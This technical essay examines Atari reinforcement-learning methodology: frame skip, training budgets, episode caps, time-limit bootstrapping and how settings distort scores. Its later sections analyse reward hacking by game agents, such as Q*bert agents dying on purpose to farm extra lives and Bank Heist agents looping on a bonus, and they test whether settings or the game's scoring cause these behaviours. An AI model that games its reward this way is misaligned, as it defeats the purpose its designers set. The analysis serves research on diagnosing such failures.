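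Castro varied frame skip and frame stacking for DQN on five games, with five runs per setting, and reports that both can have a big impact on performance. He thinks this suggests that a single Atari screen doesn't contain everything the agent needs to know. The effect of stacking supports that conclusion, since stacking gives the agent earlier images. The effect of frame skip alone doesn't, because repeating actions also lowered the best achievable score in Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues' grid world, where the agent only needed to know which cell it was in. Castro also doesn't mention adjusting the discount factor, so larger frame skips in his test may have lengthened the agent's time horizon as well as slowed its reactions.

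### When two frame skips multiply

An environment can have its own frame skip, separate from a wrapper's. Castro lists a default of 4 in the ALE's settings, and Stable-Baselines3's *Atari Wrappers* documentation gives the same default. If the environment and the wrapper both repeat each action four times, each decision lasts 16 frames.

This happened in *Optimistic Policy Regularization*, a March 2026 paper that discloses the resulting frame skip of 16 as a deviation from the usual protocol. Its agents made 3.75 decisions per second. With $\gamma$ still at 0.99, their horizon was 26.7 seconds. A stack of four images covered about a second of play.

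Skipping frames twice may also defeat the pooling step. If the inner frame skip returns only its last frame, the wrapper receives frames 4, 8, 12 and 16 and pools the last two, which are both even-numbered. An object that the game draws only on odd frames would then disappear, as the lasers did in the 2013 version of Space Invaders. The effect on that game can't have been severe, since the paper's agent scored 1,468 points, against 1,000 for the published PPO agent that the paper cites.

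Some games do show the pattern that slower reactions would produce. The paper's baseline is an ordinary PPO agent with a larger network, which it ran with the same frame skip of 16. Here are its scores from one run, next to the published PPO scores at a frame skip of 4:

| Game | PPO with larger network, frame skip 16 | Published PPO, frame skip 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 14 | 21 |
| Breakout | 86 | 339 |
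| Frostbite | 8,963 | 314 |
| James Bond | 73,040 | 511 |

The agent that reacted more slowly did worse in the two games where the player has to return a ball, and far better in Frostbite and James Bond. The longer horizon may have helped in those two games. But the larger network and other differences between the implementations could also account for much of the gap, so the table can't show how much was due to frame skip.

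Some software guards against accidentally multiplying frame skips. The Atari code in pytorch_seed_rl, a training library, stops with an error unless the environment's name contains "NoFrameskip". Otherwise, it adds its own frame skip of 4.

### Frames and steps

Frame skip makes training budgets ambiguous because researchers count both emulator frames and agent steps, and one step is one decision. The same amount of training can look four or sixteen times larger in one unit than in the other:

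| Training budget | Agent steps | Emulator frames | Playing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DQN budget, frame skip 4 | 50 million | 200 million | 38.6 days |
| *Optimistic Policy Regularization*, frame skip 16 | 10 million | 160 million | 30.9 days |
| Atari 100k, frame skip 4 | 100,000 | 400,000 | 1.9 hours |

Atari 100k is a benchmark for agents that learn from little experience. The 100k in its name is a number of steps, while the standard budget is usually given in frames. Castro describes 200 million frames as around 38 hours of play, but at 60 frames per second they last more than 38 days.

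*Optimistic Policy Regularization* reports a median human-normalized score of 148.4% after one fifth as many decisions as the published agents used for comparison. Measured in frames, its agents had only 20% less experience. The paper acknowledges this and says the comparison shows fewer decisions under coarser control, not matched sample efficiency. It also corrects a learning curve whose horizontal axis labelled agent steps as raw frames, which made training look one sixteenth as long as it was.

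The unit used to measure training can also favour one frame skip over another. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured training in decisions, with 250,000 per training period. That is about 4.6 hours of play with a frame skip of 4 and 23 hours with a frame skip of 20. Their agent with the longer frame skip scored lower in Seaquest even though it saw five times as much of the game. Hessel and colleagues measured training in frames, so their agent without action repetition made more decisions but also took more computation to train. They report that repeating actions had an even larger advantage when training was measured in computing time.

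The original DQN paper reports training for 10 million frames but leaves unclear which frames were counted. If they were emulator frames, then at a frame skip of 4 the agent made 2.5 million decisions in 46 hours of play. If they were only the frames on which the agent acted, it made 10 million decisions in 185 hours.

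## Frame caps: when the clock ends the game

Researchers also count frames to apply the frame cap, which stops a game even if it is not over. Bellemare and colleagues needed a cap for only a few games that might never end, but they applied their five-minute limit to every game, in both training and testing. Toromanoff and colleagues reject both this limit and the later 30-minute one. They argue for no cap at all, though in practice they used a cap of 100 hours.

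| Cap in frames | Playing time | Decisions at frame skip 4 | Fewest episodes in 200 million frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18,000 | 5 minutes | 4,500 | about 11,100 |
| 108,000 | 30 minutes | 27,000 | about 1,850 |
| 21.6 million | 100 hours | 5.4 million | 9 |

A frame cap during evaluation changes what the score measures, from points in a whole game to points within a time limit, but it doesn't affect the agent. A cap during training can change the agent, because the learner has to assign a value to the state in which time ran out and never experiences play beyond that point.

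### Is the clock part of the task?

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two tasks that researchers easily confuse. In a time-limited task, the agent should collect as much reward as possible before time runs out. In a time-unlimited task, the agent should behave well for as long as the task lasts, and researchers restart the task now and then only to give the agent more varied experience.

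The two tasks need different learning targets. Let $n$ be the number of decisions left before the limit and $V$ the estimated value of a state. For a time-limited task, the target is

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{at every end, including the time limit} \\ r + \gamma V(s',\, n-1) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For a time-unlimited task, it is

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the task itself has ended} \\ r + \gamma V(s') & \text{otherwise, including at the time limit} \end{cases}$$

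The first target treats the time limit as a termination, so a state's value depends on how much time remains. The second treats it as a truncation and bootstraps through it, which removes that dependence.

Trouble comes from combining the two. Many agents stop bootstrapping at the time limit, as in the first target, but can't see the clock, as in the second. They then get conflicting targets for states that look the same. In the earlier example with a reward of 1 and a next state worth 5, the target is 5.95 in the middle of an episode and 1 at the cutoff. If the cutoff follows a fraction $p$ of the visits to a state, the estimate settles at the average,

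$$r + (1-p)\,\gamma V(s')$$

which is about 5.46 for $p = 0.1$. To the agent, the time limit looks like a random chance of sudden death.

That chance also depends on the agent's own behaviour. Pardo and colleagues point out that an agent that stays in its starting state for a whole episode of $T$ steps would see the episode end there on one step in $T$, while an agent that always moves away would never see it end there. As the agent's behaviour changes, old experiences in its replay memory no longer reflect where episodes end.

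### Jumping at the last moment

Pardo and colleagues show why the clock matters with what they call the Last Moment problem. An agent starts in state A, where it can stay and receive no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. Once in B, it cannot leave and receives a reward of -1 on every later step. The episode lasts exactly $T$ steps, so the agent should jump on the last one.

Without discounting, the values with $n$ steps left are:

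| Steps left | Jump now | Stay, then play perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 |
| 10 | −8 | 1 |

An agent that knows the remaining time can learn this table and collect 1 point per episode. An agent without that information sees the same state A at every step. If it always jumps, it jumps on the first step and loses 8 points in a ten-step episode. If it jumps at random, it will usually jump too early. Its best policy is never to jump, which scores 0.

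If the time limit were only an interruption, the agent should never jump. With $\gamma = 0.99$, being stuck in B forever is worth −100, so jumping is worth $1 - 99 = -98$. The best action therefore depends on whether researchers treat the time limit as part of the task.

A small grid world shows how ignoring the clock can also make an agent too optimistic. The agent has three steps to reach a goal worth 50 or another worth 20, and each move costs 1 point. Without a clock, its estimate for a cell next to the larger goal converges to 49. For cells further away, it learns

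$$V(s) = -1 + \tfrac{2}{3}\,\gamma \max_{s'} V(s')$$

because the episode continues after two thirds of its moves. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this gives about 31 at two moves from the goal, 20 at three and 12 at four. The goal is out of reach from four moves away, so the agent should stay put and lose nothing. Instead it sets off towards a reward it can't collect in time.

### Time-awareness and partial-episode bootstrapping

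For time-limited tasks, Pardo and colleagues add the remaining time to the agent's input, which they call time-awareness. They tested this with PPO on 19 simulated control tasks, where most episodes lasted 1,000 steps, and found that it significantly improved performance and stability. On some tasks, the ordinary agent matched the time-aware one at first and then levelled off. They attribute this to the conflicting targets, which become more frequent as the agent improves and survives until the time limit more often.

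For time-unlimited tasks, "Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning" proposes continuing to bootstrap at the time limit, a method called partial-episode bootstrapping. This requires the software to report why an episode ended.

In the paper's Hopper experiments, where a simulated one-legged robot earns reward for moving forward, the two remedies produced different behavior. The time-aware agent, trained on 300-step episodes, learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out. This gained it some extra distance, but it would have fallen over if the simulation had continued. The agent trained with partial-episode bootstrapping learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours, although its training episodes lasted only 200 or 300 steps (the paper gives both figures). Each policy is good at its own task but would be a poor choice for the other.

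The same correction also made a replay memory less harmful. On another grid world with a limit of 200 steps, ordinary Q-learning got much worse as the memory grew. When the agent bootstrapped at the time limit, it learned much faster and the memory's size made almost no difference. The problem is probably less serious for Atari agents, even though DQN relies on a large replay memory, because Atari time limits are much longer.

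Gymnasium's separate flags for termination and truncation let an agent apply this correction, whereas its predecessor, OpenAI Gym, didn't clearly separate the two. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Gymnasium*, give the example of a car race over a fixed number of laps. If the end of the last lap counts as termination, the agent can cross the line at a speed that would make it crash moments later. If it counts as truncation, the agent learns to drive as though the race will go on, which is safer but slower. Researchers still have to decide which behaviour they want, and the separate flags help only if the learning algorithm uses them rather than merging them into one terminal flag.

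A similar question arises when researchers train language models by reinforcement learning and stop each answer at a fixed number of tokens (words or pieces of words). Suppose a careful method would give the right answer 80% of the time without a limit, but half of its answers hit the limit before finishing, regardless of whether they would have been right. If unfinished answers earn 0, the method averages 0.4 and scores lower than a quick guess that is right half the time. If training leaves unfinished answers out, which is called overlong filtering, the method averages 0.8, but training does little to teach the model to finish in time. Punishing unfinished answers makes sense if users will face the same limit, and leaving them out makes more sense if the limit exists only to save computation during training.

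### How much a training cap matters on Atari

Suppose researchers train an Atari agent with a 30-minute cap and wrongly mark the last state as terminal. With $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards far in the future count for little. If the agent earns rewards at a steady rate, a state $n$ decisions before the cap loses a share $\gamma^n$ of its value, which is 37% at 100 decisions and less than 1% at 500. The cap therefore mainly affects the last 100 or so of 27,000 decisions, or about seven seconds of play.

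The false terminal flag is also rare. Even if every game runs to the cap, only one experience in 27,000 has it, so a replay memory of a million experiences contains about 37 such flags.

The errors could still spread to earlier states if the agent can't tell early play from late play. In the extreme case, every state looks the same, every game runs to the cap and the agent earns a constant reward. The fraction $p$ is then $1/T$, and the estimate falls short of the uncapped value by:

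| Discount factor | 5-minute cap | 30-minute cap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| 0.999 | 18% | 3.6% |

These errors don't necessarily change the agent's behaviour, since they lower the values of good and bad actions alike. Of the cases here, only the short cap combined with the longer horizon produces an error large enough to worry about.

Pardo and colleagues note that agents that can't observe the remaining time do reasonably well in the ALE, because they "hardly ever" reach the five-minute limit. Strong agents run out of time more often. Toromanoff and colleagues report that in easy games such as Atlantis and Enduro the agent never dies, so the time limit ends every episode. Even in those games, the calculation above suggests that the limit has only a small effect on the learning target at the usual discount factor.

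A cap may matter more because of the experience it excludes. An agent trained in five-minute episodes never practises positions that take ten minutes to reach, and bootstrapping can't supply reliable values for states the agent has never visited. But longer episodes mean fewer fresh starts. If each game could last 100 hours, an agent that never loses would begin only nine or ten games in 200 million frames.

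### What a cap does to the score

Evaluation scores aren't discounted, so points earned in the last minute before the cap count as much as those earned in the first, and the cap can exclude many points the agent would have earned later. Toromanoff and colleagues note that when an agent never dies, its score grows roughly in proportion to the time allowed. Such an agent scores about six times as much in 30 minutes as in five without playing any better.

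An agent that usually dies within two minutes gains almost nothing from the extra time. To see what happens in between, suppose several agents each score one point per minute and have a constant chance of losing the game at any moment. If an agent survives for $m$ minutes on average, its expected score under a cap of $C$ minutes is $m(1 - e^{-C/m})$:

| Average survival without a cap | 5-minute cap | 30-minute cap | No cap |
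|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10 minutes | 3.9 | 9.5 | 10 |
| 100 minutes | 4.9 | 25.9 | 100 |

The agent that survives for 100 minutes on average scores ten times as much as the one that survives for ten when there is no cap, but only about 24% more with a five-minute cap.

A cap can reverse the ranking of two agents because it favours fast scoring over survival. Suppose a reckless agent scores two points per minute and survives for three minutes on average, while a careful one scores one point per minute and survives for 20. If each agent's risk of dying is constant over time, the reckless agent has the higher average score under a five-minute cap (4.9 to 4.4), but the careful one has the higher average under a 30-minute cap (15.5 to 6).

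The cap can completely hide differences between strong agents. Toromanoff and colleagues note that Rainbow, Ape-X and IQN, all descendants of DQN, have almost identical published scores in games such as Atlantis and Video Pinball. They explain that all three reach the time limit with about the highest score possible in 30 minutes, so the small gaps between their scores are of little use for comparing the algorithms. As agents improve, this happens in more games.

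### Two Atlantis scores

The most visible error caused by a missing cap was in the reported results for C51, an agent that learns the whole distribution of possible returns instead of only their average. *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2017) first reported a mean human-normalized score of 1,010% over 57 games. An erratum lowered this to 701% because evaluation games in Atlantis had lasted longer than the standard 30 minutes.

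| | Original evaluation | With the 30-minute cap |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantis, raw score | 3.7 million | 841,075 |
| Atlantis, human-normalized | 22,824% | 5,199% |
| Mean over 57 games | 1,010% | 701% |
| Median over 57 games | 178% | 178% |

The drop in Atlantis alone, averaged over 57 games, accounts for the entire fall of 309 percentage points in the mean. The median didn't change, because C51's Atlantis score stayed far above it. C51 still had a higher mean than the other agents the paper considered comparable, the best of which had 592%.

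According to the erratum, 841,075 points is probably close to the most an agent can score in Atlantis in 30 minutes. At that rate, about 28,000 points per minute, scoring 3.7 million points would take more than two hours.

Toromanoff and colleagues found what looks like the same problem in the paper that introduced PPO. They quote its Atlantis score as 2,311,815 and call it "almost certainly wrong" because it seems impossible to reach in 30 minutes. At the scoring rate in the C51 correction, it would take about 82 minutes. But if the agent's games ran longer than 30 minutes, the score is genuine and only the comparison with capped agents is wrong.

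The cap also makes comparison with human records unfair. The Atlantis record is 10,604,840 points, which would take more than six hours at C51's rate of 841,075 points in 30 minutes. At that rate, an agent would get a record-normalized score of about 8% under a 30-minute cap and about 1% under a five-minute cap. If C51's score is near the maximum, no agent could approach the record under either cap.

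### Rainbow at three time limits

Toromanoff and colleagues measured the effect of the cap directly by scoring Rainbow and their own Rainbow-IQN at three time limits. These are record-normalized scores over 58 games, after 200 million frames of training:

| | 5 minutes | 30 minutes | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow, median | 2.35% | 2.61% | 2.83% |
| Rainbow, mean | 14.86% | 17.09% | 24.54% |
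| Rainbow, games above the record | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Rainbow-IQN, median | 2.61% | 2.81% | 3.13% |
| Rainbow-IQN, mean | 17.62% | 20.18% | 30.89% |
| Rainbow-IQN, games above the record | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Removing the five-minute limit raises Rainbow's median score across games by about a fifth and its mean by about two thirds. The limit therefore has a modest effect in a typical game, where the agent is far below the record however long it plays, and a very large effect in a few games.

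The difference is still big enough that comparing results from papers with different caps could make the weaker agent look better. Rainbow-IQN has the higher median at every time limit, but Rainbow's median with no limit, 2.83%, is slightly above Rainbow-IQN's at 30 minutes and clearly above Rainbow-IQN's 2.61% at five minutes. The ranking of the two agents is less certain than the effect of the time limit, since Toromanoff and colleagues trained each agent only once on most games.

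The mean with no limit also depends on an arbitrary choice. Rainbow-IQN was still playing and scoring after 100 hours in Atlantis, Defender and Asteroids, so those scores have no natural upper bound. Toromanoff and colleagues counted each of these games as 200% of the record. Together the three games contribute about 10.3 percentage points to the mean over 58 games, almost as much as the whole rise from 20.18% to 30.89%. A different ceiling would change the mean but not the median.

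Rainbow-IQN learned to play Asteroids indefinitely in all five training runs, while Rainbow did so in none of its five. A short cap could hide this difference.

### Limiting the time without reward

Toromanoff and colleagues couldn't simply remove the cap, because some games got stuck, BattleZone consistently and Yars' Revenge less often. They attribute this to an emulator bug, since more than 20 hours of random actions brought no reward and didn't end the game. A single undetected case could spoil an entire training run, because the agent would keep collecting useless experience.

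Toromanoff and colleagues therefore replaced the usual cap with a rule that ends the game after five minutes (18,000 frames) without any reward. An agent that keeps scoring can play on, up to a practical maximum of 100 hours. The rule ends stuck games, including games of Tennis in which the agent won't serve. They point out that under an ordinary cap agents still learned to do nothing, and the cap only limited how long they did it.

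If a game is truly stuck, it makes little difference whether the software reports termination or truncation, because no more reward is possible and the correct future value is zero either way. The choice matters more in Tennis, where a player who finally served could still win points. Marking the end as terminal there would teach the agent that the position has a value of zero.

The rule doesn't stop an agent that repeats a small reward forever, because each repetition restarts the five-minute timer. Long games can also expose scoring faults. Toromanoff and colleagues found that in Asterix, Video Pinball and Defender, the emulator subtracts a million points when the score reaches a million, so a better agent can end up with a lower score. They recommend ignoring such implausibly large drops in score.

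Emulation time is another argument for keeping some cap. Bellemare and colleagues reported that the ALE runs at up to 6,000 frames per second. At that speed, a 100-hour game takes an hour to emulate and a 30-minute game takes 18 seconds, not counting the time the agent needs to choose its actions.

### Caps in recent work

In *ANO*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a new variant of PPO on 40 Atari games and capped episode length only where games fail to end. They limited Atlantis to 27,000 steps, the usual 30 minutes at frame skip 4, because good play there can continue forever.

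The researchers needed a second cap for TRPO, an older algorithm in their comparison. Some TRPO agents stopped finishing games of Elevator Action and Tutankham, and because scores were recorded only at game over, these agents had no score. The researchers retrained all TRPO agents with a limit of 30,000 steps, about 33 minutes. The limit cut short only games of Elevator Action, often with a score near zero because the agent was surviving but had stopped scoring. A researcher who leaves out the cap and averages only finished games can therefore miss the agents that got stuck.

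*AtariBench*, a benchmark for vision-language models, scores every model over a fixed window of 30 seconds. If the game ends early, it restarts at once and the model keeps adding to its total. The stated reason is that, when play stops at game over, a small change in the instructions can alter how long a model survives and therefore its score. A fixed window gives every model the same playing time.

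The evidence for that reason is mixed. In Phoenix, telling Gemini 2.5 Flash that avoiding bombs was its top priority raised its average score from 177.9 to 195.4. But *AtariBench* reports a standard error of 19.5 for 30 ordinary Phoenix runs of the same model, so the 17.5-point gain could easily be chance. Given the same instruction, Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned survival less often in its reasoning.

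The fixed window did make scores steadier. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the standard deviation between runs fell from 36.3 to 13.7 points in Demon Attack and from 106.6 to 86.6 in Phoenix, although the fixed-window figures come from only ten runs per game.

The drawback of *AtariBench*'s 30-second window is that survival counts for much less. A model that dies loses only the time it takes to start scoring again, and no model can reach the later stages of a long game. The window may also cover less than 30 seconds of play at normal speed. *AtariBench* assumes 30 frames per second and repeats each action for three frames, so the window contains 300 actions and 900 frames. If these are single emulator frames, they last only 15 seconds at the console's actual speed of 60 frames per second.

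## Which odd behaviours come from the settings and which from the game score

Trained Atari agents sometimes avoid serving, collect the same bonus over and over, or die on purpose. A preprocessing setting can cause these behaviours, but so can the game's scoring or a failure to learn. If a setting is the cause, researchers can change it, but if the scoring is the cause, a more capable agent may only exploit it better.

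### Altered objectives, learning aids and reward hacking

A setting *alters the objective* if the best policy for the training objective is no longer the best for the raw score. It is a *learning aid* if it leaves the best policy unchanged but makes it easier to find. *Reward hacking* here means exploiting the game's scoring in a way that defeats the designer's purpose, such as scoring endlessly without finishing a level.

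*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) uses a broader definition of reward hacking, which covers any case where optimizing an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. In Atari training, the training objective is a proxy for the raw score, which is itself a proxy for the play the designer wanted. By this definition, an agent that avoided strikes in Bowling because of clipping would also be reward hacking. Distinguishing the two proxies makes it easier to see whether the training objective or the game score needs fixing.

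Skalse and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the true return. They show that this almost never holds across all possible policies. So if clipping does more than rescale a game's rewards, it will nearly always rank some pair of policies in the wrong order. This affects a particular agent only if the wrongly ordered policies include the best ones, or ones the agent has to choose between.

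One setting can both alter the objective and help learning. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average raw score of a policy $\pi$. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy for the raw score, $\pi_o$ the best policy for the training objective and $\pi_a$ the policy the agent actually learns. The points the agent misses are

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_a) = \big[J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_o)\big] + \big[J(\pi_o) - J(\pi_a)\big]$$

An agent can fall short of the best possible score because a setting changed its objective and because it learned that objective imperfectly. Suppose the best possible score is 100 and an agent trained on the raw score reaches only 40. With a setting turned on, the best policy for the new objective scores 70, and the agent reaches 60. Even a perfect learner would now score 30 points below the maximum, but the agent scores 20 more than before.

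When Hessel and colleagues trained their agent on undiscounted returns, it did very poorly overall across the 57 games, but in Bowling it beat Rainbow and Ape-X, two much stronger agents. Discounting therefore helps agents learn in most games, but in a game with long-delayed points, its effect on the objective can outweigh that benefit.

### A test for blaming a setting

To help identify the cause of an odd behaviour, researchers can ask whether the policy that maximizes the raw score would behave the same way, and whether the behaviour vanishes when they change only the suspected setting and retrain.

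| | Behaviour vanishes without the setting | Behaviour remains without the setting |
|---|---|---|
| Best-scoring policy would not do this | The setting is to blame | Another setting or a failure to learn is to blame |
| Best-scoring policy would do this | The setting helped the agent find high-scoring play | The game's scoring is to blame |

Blaming a setting for steering the agent away from a higher score takes five premises:

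1. With the setting, the agent behaves this way in most training runs.
2. With only that setting changed, it stops.
3. It still plays competently after the change.
4. The best policy for the raw score, under the same rules and time limit, would avoid the behaviour.
5. The behaviour earns more of the training objective than the higher-scoring alternative does.

The first three show that the setting causes the behaviour, and the fourth shows that the behaviour lowers the game score. The fifth shows that the setting changed the objective and didn't just make good play harder to learn. Researchers can often check the fifth with a short calculation, without training anything.

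If an odd behaviour disappears when reward clipping is removed, that is evidence that clipping caused it only if the unclipped agent still learned to play the game. In Star Gunner, Double DQN with Pop-Art scored below random play without clipping, so any odd behaviour the clipped agent had learned would be absent there, whether or not clipping caused it.

The test works for weak agents if researchers compare the observed behaviour with an alternative the agent could plausibly carry out. This matters because real agents are rarely close to optimal. Half of Rainbow-IQN's record-normalized scores are below about 3%, so what a perfect player would do may have little bearing on what the agent does. If the alternative earns more points but less of the training objective, training pushes even a weak agent away from the higher-scoring behaviour. If it earns more of both, the agent has not learned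 it.

The cause is harder to identify when two settings may each be enough to produce the same failure, as may be the case in Skiing. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use the game as an example of a delayed reward that is hard to trace back to the actions that earned it. The agent loses between 3 and 7 points at every step, depending on the time elapsed, and receives a large reward at the end that depends on how many pairs of flags it has passed between. Two common training settings, reward clipping and discounting, could each add to this difficulty. Clipping makes the final reward no larger than one step's penalty, so steering for the flags gains the agent little. Discounting with $\gamma = 0.99$ makes a reward 500 steps away count for less than 1% of its value, and at up to 7 points per step, a run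 near the record score of −3,272 takes roughly 500 steps or more.

If two settings can each cause the same odd behaviour, removing only one might change little, and researchers would wrongly conclude that neither setting is responsible. To detect this, they need four versions of the agent: one with both settings, one with neither, and one with each setting alone.

Ordinary deep agents scored worse than random play in Skiing. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimized for a proxy earns less true reward than some base policy. If random play is the base policy, the Skiing result would count. This definition gives a clear threshold, but it doesn't identify the cause of a low score. The Star Gunner agent also scored below random play, simply because it had failed to learn.

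Many reports of odd behaviour also rest on very few runs. Suppose a behaviour appears in half of all runs, whatever the settings. With one run using a setting and one run without it, there is a 25% chance that the behaviour appears only in the run with the setting. With five runs of each, the chance that it appears in all five with the setting and none without it is about 0.1%. Toromanoff and colleagues, who report most of the cases below, trained each agent five times on 14 games and once on the rest. Of the games where they describe reward loops, only Krull had five runs per agent, while Bank Heist, Tennis and River Raid had one.

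Some faults don't lower the score, so the test can't detect them. Delfosse and colleagues found that agents trained on Pong rely more on the opponent's paddle than on the ball. This shortcut works because the opponent follows the ball closely, with a correlation above 99% between their vertical positions. When the researchers made the opponent invisible but left it playing, the agents did no better than random play.

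### Deliberate deaths in Q*bert

In Q*bert, the player hops between platforms while enemies give chase. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained networks to play it with an evolution strategy. Each round, their program made 798 variants of a network by adding random noise to its weights, and each variant played one game. The program then made the next network by averaging the 50 variants with the highest game scores, giving more weight to the better ones.

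The program ranked networks by their total score, so training involved no discounting. Chrabaszcz and colleagues also left rewards unclipped and let episodes continue after a death, so that networks could learn strategies that span several lives. They still used a frame skip of 4 and capped episodes at 25,000 steps, about 28 minutes if a step is one decision.

One of the evolved agents collected some points and then, instead of finishing the level, waited until an enemy was right beside it and jumped off the platform. The enemy followed, and both died. Killing the enemy earned the agent enough points for an extra life, which replaced the one it had lost, so it could keep doing this.

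The behaviour comes from the game's scoring, because each cycle adds points and leaves the number of lives unchanged. This is reward hacking, since the agent gains points by giving up on the level. Clipping, discounting and life-loss termination can't have caused the behaviour, because training used none of them. Removing the cap would only let the cycle run longer.

The cycle is still not the best way to score. Another agent evolved by the same method finished the first level and then hopped around, apparently at random, until the platforms began to blink and it gained close to a million points from what seems to be a bug in the game. The two other five-hour runs in Q*bert averaged about 16,700 and 5,100 points, and the human record is 2.4 million. Strictly applied, the test therefore implies that a score-maximizing policy wouldn't include deliberate deaths. But the cycle earns more than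 losing the remaining lives in the ordinary way, and that local advantage is enough for evolution to select it.

Life-loss termination would remove the reason to learn the cycle, because extra lives would have no value. Even the points for the enemy would count only if they arrived during the same decision as the jump. The agent might then look better behaved, but the scoring would be just as easy to exploit.

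How easily an agent can use the blinking-platform bug depends on a different setting, whether sticky actions are turned on. The bug worked in 8 of 30 test games that differed only in their starting conditions. Machado and colleagues point out that a game with random starting conditions is still deterministic once it starts, so an agent can exploit bugs in Q*bert with a perfectly timed sequence of actions. Sticky actions would disrupt that timing and make the bug harder to use, but it would still earn as many points when it worked.

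Turning off reward clipping can also produce odd behaviour. In Space Invaders, the best evolved agent hit the mothership every time it appeared. In Alien, the agent went for an item that made it invincible and then waited where enemies emerge, but it couldn't tell when the invincibility had run out. Chrabaszcz and colleagues attribute both habits to unclipped rewards, which they say sometimes draw the agent away from the game's main goal. The mothership result in Time Pilot makes this plausible, but they didn't train an agent with clipped rewards for comparison.

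In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) report another agent that died on purpose, this time in Road Runner, so that it could replay the first level for more points. They trained it without clipping, so clipping isn't needed for this kind of exploit either. A large penalty for dying would be a natural remedy, and in Road Runner they set one bigger than anything the agent could win in an episode. They couldn't do the same in Space Invaders because their agent there clipped its rewards, so no penalty could count for more than 1.

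### Collecting the same bonus in Bank Heist

Toromanoff and colleagues found that a bonus in Bank Heist reappears whenever the player changes level. Their agent learned to keep collecting this bonus until time ran out, and its score stayed low. They saw very similar loops in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) lists three of these loops as reward hacking but also describes them as sub-optimal. Under the definitions used here, a loop can be both only if it earns more points than the alternatives within the agent's reach. If the agent could earn more through ordinary play, it is stuck in the loop rather than exploiting the scoring.

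Whether an odd behaviour comes from the settings or the game score can depend on the time limit. Machado and colleagues note that in some games an agent can maximize its score by repeating small rewards while ignoring what people would consider the main goal. With no time limit, an agent that can safely repeat such a loop forever can score without limit. The Bank Heist record is 82,058 points. To match it by looping, an agent would need to earn about 2,700 points per minute in a 30-minute game, but only about 14 per minute in a 100-hour game, the maximum that Toromanoff and colleagues allowed. Their agent scored poorly, so it must have earned fewer than 14 points per minute from its loop, or its games must have ended well before 100 hours.

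Clipping is an obvious suspect, because it makes a small bonus count as much as a large reward elsewhere. But discounting can trap an agent in a loop even when all rewards are the same size. Suppose a loop pays 1 every 20 decisions. Elsewhere the agent could earn 1 every 10 decisions, but it must first cross a stretch of $g$ decisions without reward. Counting from the moment the next bonus is due, the agent does better to stay if

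$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma^{20}} > \frac{\gamma^{g}}{1-\gamma^{10}}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, this holds once the gap $g$ exceeds about 64 decisions, or a little over four seconds of play. The agent would then pass up twice the income for the rest of the game to avoid a short gap. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the gap would have to exceed about 46 seconds.

An experiment by Hessel and colleagues gives some support to this explanation. Their agent adjusted its own discount factor to improve its undiscounted return. In Bank Heist and Tutankham, two of the games with reported loops, its horizon grew from the usual 100 decisions or so to around 1,000. The longer horizon apparently helped in those games, which would make sense if agents with shorter horizons were settling for nearby rewards. But the horizon grew just as long in Robotank, which has no reported loops. The researchers also don't describe how the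 agent played.

In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who must climb to the top floor to free her joey, but agents tend to stay near the bottom and punch monkeys. Delfosse and colleagues attribute this to the game's rewards, because punching monkeys earns more in total than making the climb. Toromanoff and colleagues instead attribute it to poor exploration, and suggest that clipping may make the problem worse by hiding a larger reward for reaching the next level.

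When Delfosse and colleagues added a reward based on the distance to the joey, their agents completed the level. This doesn't settle the cause of the original behaviour, because rewarding every step closer also solves the exploration problem. *HackAtari* (2024), a collection of modified Atari games, adds evidence for exploration as a cause. With the enemies removed, a person can walk safely to the end of the level, but PPO agents hadn't learned to do so because they had never received a reward for it in training. None of these experiments removed reward clipping alone, so its contribution is unknown.

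### Refusing to serve and ignoring fuel

In Tennis, random play loses far more points than it wins, and agents learn never to serve. An agent that never serves scores 0. Random play scores −23.9 and the human tester −8.3, so refusing to play earns a human-normalized score of

$$\frac{0 + 23.9}{-8.3 + 23.9} \approx 153\%$$

A strong player would serve and win, so refusing to serve isn't the best policy for the raw score. But no preprocessing setting is needed to explain the refusal. If winning a point gives a reward of 1 and losing one gives −1, clipping doesn't change the rewards. Discounting isn't needed either, because an agent that expects to lose does better by not serving and getting 0, whatever the discount factor. A frame cap only limits how long the agent does nothing.

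Agents probably refuse to serve because they get stuck while learning. An agent that would lose if it played gets a higher raw score by not serving. But without serving it gets no practice, so it never becomes good enough to score higher by serving.

In River Raid, shooting a fuel container earns points immediately, while flying over it refills the tank. Toromanoff and colleagues report that agents don't recognize fuel as useful and soon die. They attribute this to missing background knowledge, since people know what fuel is for before they start to play.

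The training settings could produce the same behaviour in an agent that understood fuel perfectly. Suppose the agent earns 0.1 per decision on average, and the tank will be empty in $T$ decisions. Shooting the container brings a clipped reward of 1. With life-loss termination and $\gamma = 0.99$, refuelling and then surviving for a long time is worth up to

$$\gamma^{T}\,\frac{0.1}{1-\gamma} = 10\,\gamma^{T}$$

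This is more than 1 if the tank would run dry within about 229 decisions, or 15 seconds. So the agent should shoot containers while it has plenty of fuel and refuel when it runs low, which is sensible play.

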